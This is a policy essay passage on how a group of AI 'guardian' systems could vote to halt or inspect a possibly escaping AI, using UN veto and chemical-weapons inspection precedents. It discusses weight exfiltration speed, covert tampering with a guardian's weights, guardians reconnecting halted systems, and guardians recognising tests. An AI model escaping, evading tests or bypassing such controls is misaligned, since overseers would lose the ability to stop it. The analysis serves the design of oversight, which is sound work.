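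A lone dissenter may be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but voting provided no reliable way to identify which one. These results give more support to requiring the other guardians to examine a dissenter's evidence before acting than to letting the dissenter block action permanently.

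These tests used questions with known answers, and no model had a backer to protect. Guardians might all miss a subtle danger because they learned from similar data, and also deadlock over an obvious one because their backers disagree.

### What changes when the veto-holder is an AI system

AI guardians could exchange evidence and vote within seconds, whereas the Security Council took almost four weeks in 1994 to go from cutting its force in Rwanda to authorising a larger one. The guardians' speed would reduce deadlock when the delay comes from collecting information or drafting a text, but it would do little when their backers want different outcomes. A backer that insisted on approving its guardian's vote would also bring back the diplomatic delay.

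The threat may be just as fast. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. The UN's human workarounds are much slower. An emergency session of the General Assembly can open within 24 hours, and the debate after a veto must begin within ten working days.

If an escaping system has a 1 per cent chance each hour of spreading beyond recovery, the chance that people can still stop it is about 79 per cent after one day (0.99²⁴) but only 3 per cent after two weeks (0.99³³⁶). This rapid decline is the main reason to expect deadlock among guardians to do more damage than deadlock in the Council. Investigators of crimes in Syria could start years late and still help prosecutors, but a body that met two weeks after such an escape might be too late to stop the system.

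Testers could run an AI guardian through thousands of imaginary crises to see whether its vote depends on who is accused, a real advantage over ambassadors, who can't be tested this way. Suppose a guardian rejects 10 per cent of justified proposals to halt other firms' systems and 12 per cent of justified proposals to halt its maker's. About 3,800 test cases of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a guardian passed such tests without recognising them as tests, the other guardians would have more reason to take its vetoes seriously.

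Rivals could also train a guardian jointly, which would remove some causes of disagreement. But if they ran five copies of it, the copies would share most of their mistakes, so their five votes would be little more reliable than one.

A backer could alter its guardian after it had passed the tests. Governments change their ambassadors' instructions too, but everyone knows that an ambassador speaks for a government. A backer might make the change secretly and still present the guardian as impartial. To prevent this, the backers could register a digital fingerprint of each guardian's weights and, if the weights changed, suspend that guardian's vote until the other backers had tested it again.

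*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that the team that tunes AI agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or imposing sanctions. It also suggests rotating the overseeing agents. A firm could give an outside auditor control of the thresholds. This separation is harder to guarantee inside a government that can give orders to both teams.

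Guardians might also be able to act directly. A guardian that could cut off a data centre's computing power would not have to wait for others to supply the means, as the Council had to over Rwanda. But the same ability makes it easier for a guardian to bypass the group, and one guardian could reconnect a system that another had disconnected. Requiring signatures from several guardians to disconnect or reconnect a system would prevent this, but requiring all five would give each of them a veto again.

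### Recusal and temporary halts

The Charter's duty to abstain has rarely restrained a permanent member, partly because nobody has authority to decide who is a party to a dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article avoids that problem. A request for a challenge inspection identifies both the requesting state and the state under suspicion, and neither may take part in the Executive Council's decision on whether to stop the inspection. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within twelve hours.

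Guardians could use a similar rule, with the backer of the suspect system standing aside automatically. If the other four must all agree, a justified intervention goes ahead 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), compared with never if the conflicted guardian keeps its veto. Under a three-of-five rule, recusal makes no difference, because three of the other four must approve whether the conflicted guardian abstains or votes no. Majority voting is therefore the simpler remedy, and it also prevents a single ally of the backer from blocking an intervention, which recusal alone does not.

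Backers that will not accept majority decisions on everything might accept them for a short halt. If any two of the five guardians could stop one named system for 72 hours, a justified halt would almost always happen. It would still happen 97 per cent of the time if two of the guardians protected the target. If the guardians' errors were independent, about 8 per cent of proposals for unjustified halts would also succeed.

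That error rate would be tolerable if halts did little harm, but two firms could use the rule to disrupt a competitor's product launch. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses similar abuse by letting its Executive Council consider whether a state that abuses an inspection request should pay some of the cost. Guardians' backers could likewise pay compensation for abusive halts, and the rules could forbid a second halt on the same evidence.

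*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a system for governing large groups of AI agents. If the system's human-run branch does not respond to a warning, software automatically freezes the suspect activity, using thresholds that people set beforehand. This keeps silence or deadlock from letting a threat continue, but it depends heavily on those thresholds. The UN offers no close precedent for coercion by so few votes.

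### Deciding when a halt ends

A longer halt also needs a rule for ending it. If all five guardians must agree to lift it, the chance of lifting a mistaken halt at the first vote is the same 59 per cent calculated earlier. A second vote would help only if some guardians changed their minds, which is unlikely without new evidence. The table compares three rules, again assuming that each guardian errs independently 10 per cent of the time.

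| Votes needed to lift a halt | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken halt lifted | 99% | 92% | 59% |
| Mistaken halt lifted when one rival's guardian always refuses | 95% | 66% | 0% |
| Necessary halt lifted | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Necessary halt lifted when the suspect backer's guardian always votes to lift | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring all five votes to lift a halt would let any rival keep it in place, as the United States could with sanctions on Iraq. If three votes are enough, the default hardly matters, because one side always has a majority when all five guardians vote. Requiring four votes looks best for a system that could do irreversible harm, since the suspect backer would need three others to make a mistake, and no single rival could keep a harmless system offline. Shared errors would again weaken this protection. Under the five-vote rule, for example, they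 would raise the chance of wrongly lifting a necessary halt from 0.001 per cent to 3.9 per cent.

A fixed end date would protect against forgotten halts, but if renewal required unanimity, one uncooperative guardian could end a necessary halt, as Russia ended the UN's observer mission in Georgia in 2009. Inspections should continue even after a halt expires. Russia's veto in 2024 left the sanctions on North Korea in place but ended the UN's monitoring of them. A guardian that loses access to evidence has little chance of showing that a new halt is necessary. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend automatic end dates for governments' emergency uses of AI, with independent boards able to revoke them sooner. That makes sense for a guardian's emergency powers too, provided its access to evidence outlasts them.

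The Council has used another default for people on its list of suspected terrorists. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) describes how an independent official, the Ombudsperson, reviews requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all fifteen Council members reject it, which had never happened as of January 2025.

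An independent reviewer could similarly help lift mistaken halts, and no rival could block the decision alone. But if only a unanimous vote could overturn the reviewer, the guardian of the backer under suspicion could protect any recommendation in that backer's favour. The reviewer would in effect make the final decision. That may be acceptable when the case concerns one person's frozen bank account, but it gives the reviewer a lot of power when the case concerns an AI system that might escape.

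### Referral to people outside the group

Guardians that cannot agree could refer the case to a wider body of people. The General Assembly's record suggests that this body should be able to act on its own, such as by ordering that evidence be preserved or by extending a halt. The Assembly made similar demands over Suez and Hungary, but only Britain and France faced a powerful state willing and able to make them comply. A dispute between firms in one country could go to a court or regulator whose decision the police would enforce.

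Human judges would also bring more independent opinions than AI models. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, in the middle of the usual range for forecasters, fifty people are equivalent to about 4.6 independent votes by Kohli's formula. Fifty models with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to about 2.5. But if the judges all relied on the same guardian's summary of the evidence, they would share its mistakes. So they would need direct access to logs and experts, and a halt already in force to give them time to consult both.

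### Would powerful backers join without a veto?

The most serious objection to majority voting is that powerful backers would stay out. The great powers insisted on a veto in 1945, and the Soviet Union rejected Bernard Baruch's plan to remove the veto in matters of atomic weapons. If the leading AI powers refused to join, the remaining guardians might have no control over the most dangerous systems.

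Great powers have given up vetoes over particular measures. All five permanent members belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. None of the five can veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Russia and China also voted for the snapback mechanism for Iran, knowing they could not veto the return of sanctions.

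Outsiders can create pressure for such a concession, as they did over the Council's terrorism list. Biersteker and van den Herik recount that people on the list challenged their sanctions in court, and that the Council's members feared European governments might have to stop enforcing them. An arrangement for AI could create similar pressure if countries refused to buy chips or AI services from backers that stayed outside it, though this is an inference from a case with much lower stakes.

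The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an important weakness as a precedent. No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW, which oversees the convention. Governments may have accepted the rule because they never expected to face it. According to the same report, 51 member states had still not designated points of entry for inspectors, so even an inspection that nobody can veto could be delayed. The leading AI systems are also probably worth more to their backers than chemical weapons were to the great powers in the 1990s.

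Firms are easier to bring in than states, because a government can make participation a condition of selling AI systems or buying chips. States would need an incentive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state behind in the AI race could offer the leader concessions in return for joining. The leader might also accept majority decisions more readily if its chips could still run small computations during a dispute, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

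A realistic offer would therefore let each state keep its veto over penalties and permanent shutdowns, but not over inspections or a 72-hour halt. This resembles the partial agreement on atomic inspections in December 1946. A 72-hour halt would protect people less well than one that needed four votes to lift, because the suspect system's backer could restart it after three days. The other states could at least use those days to preserve evidence, warn network operators and prepare to contain the system.
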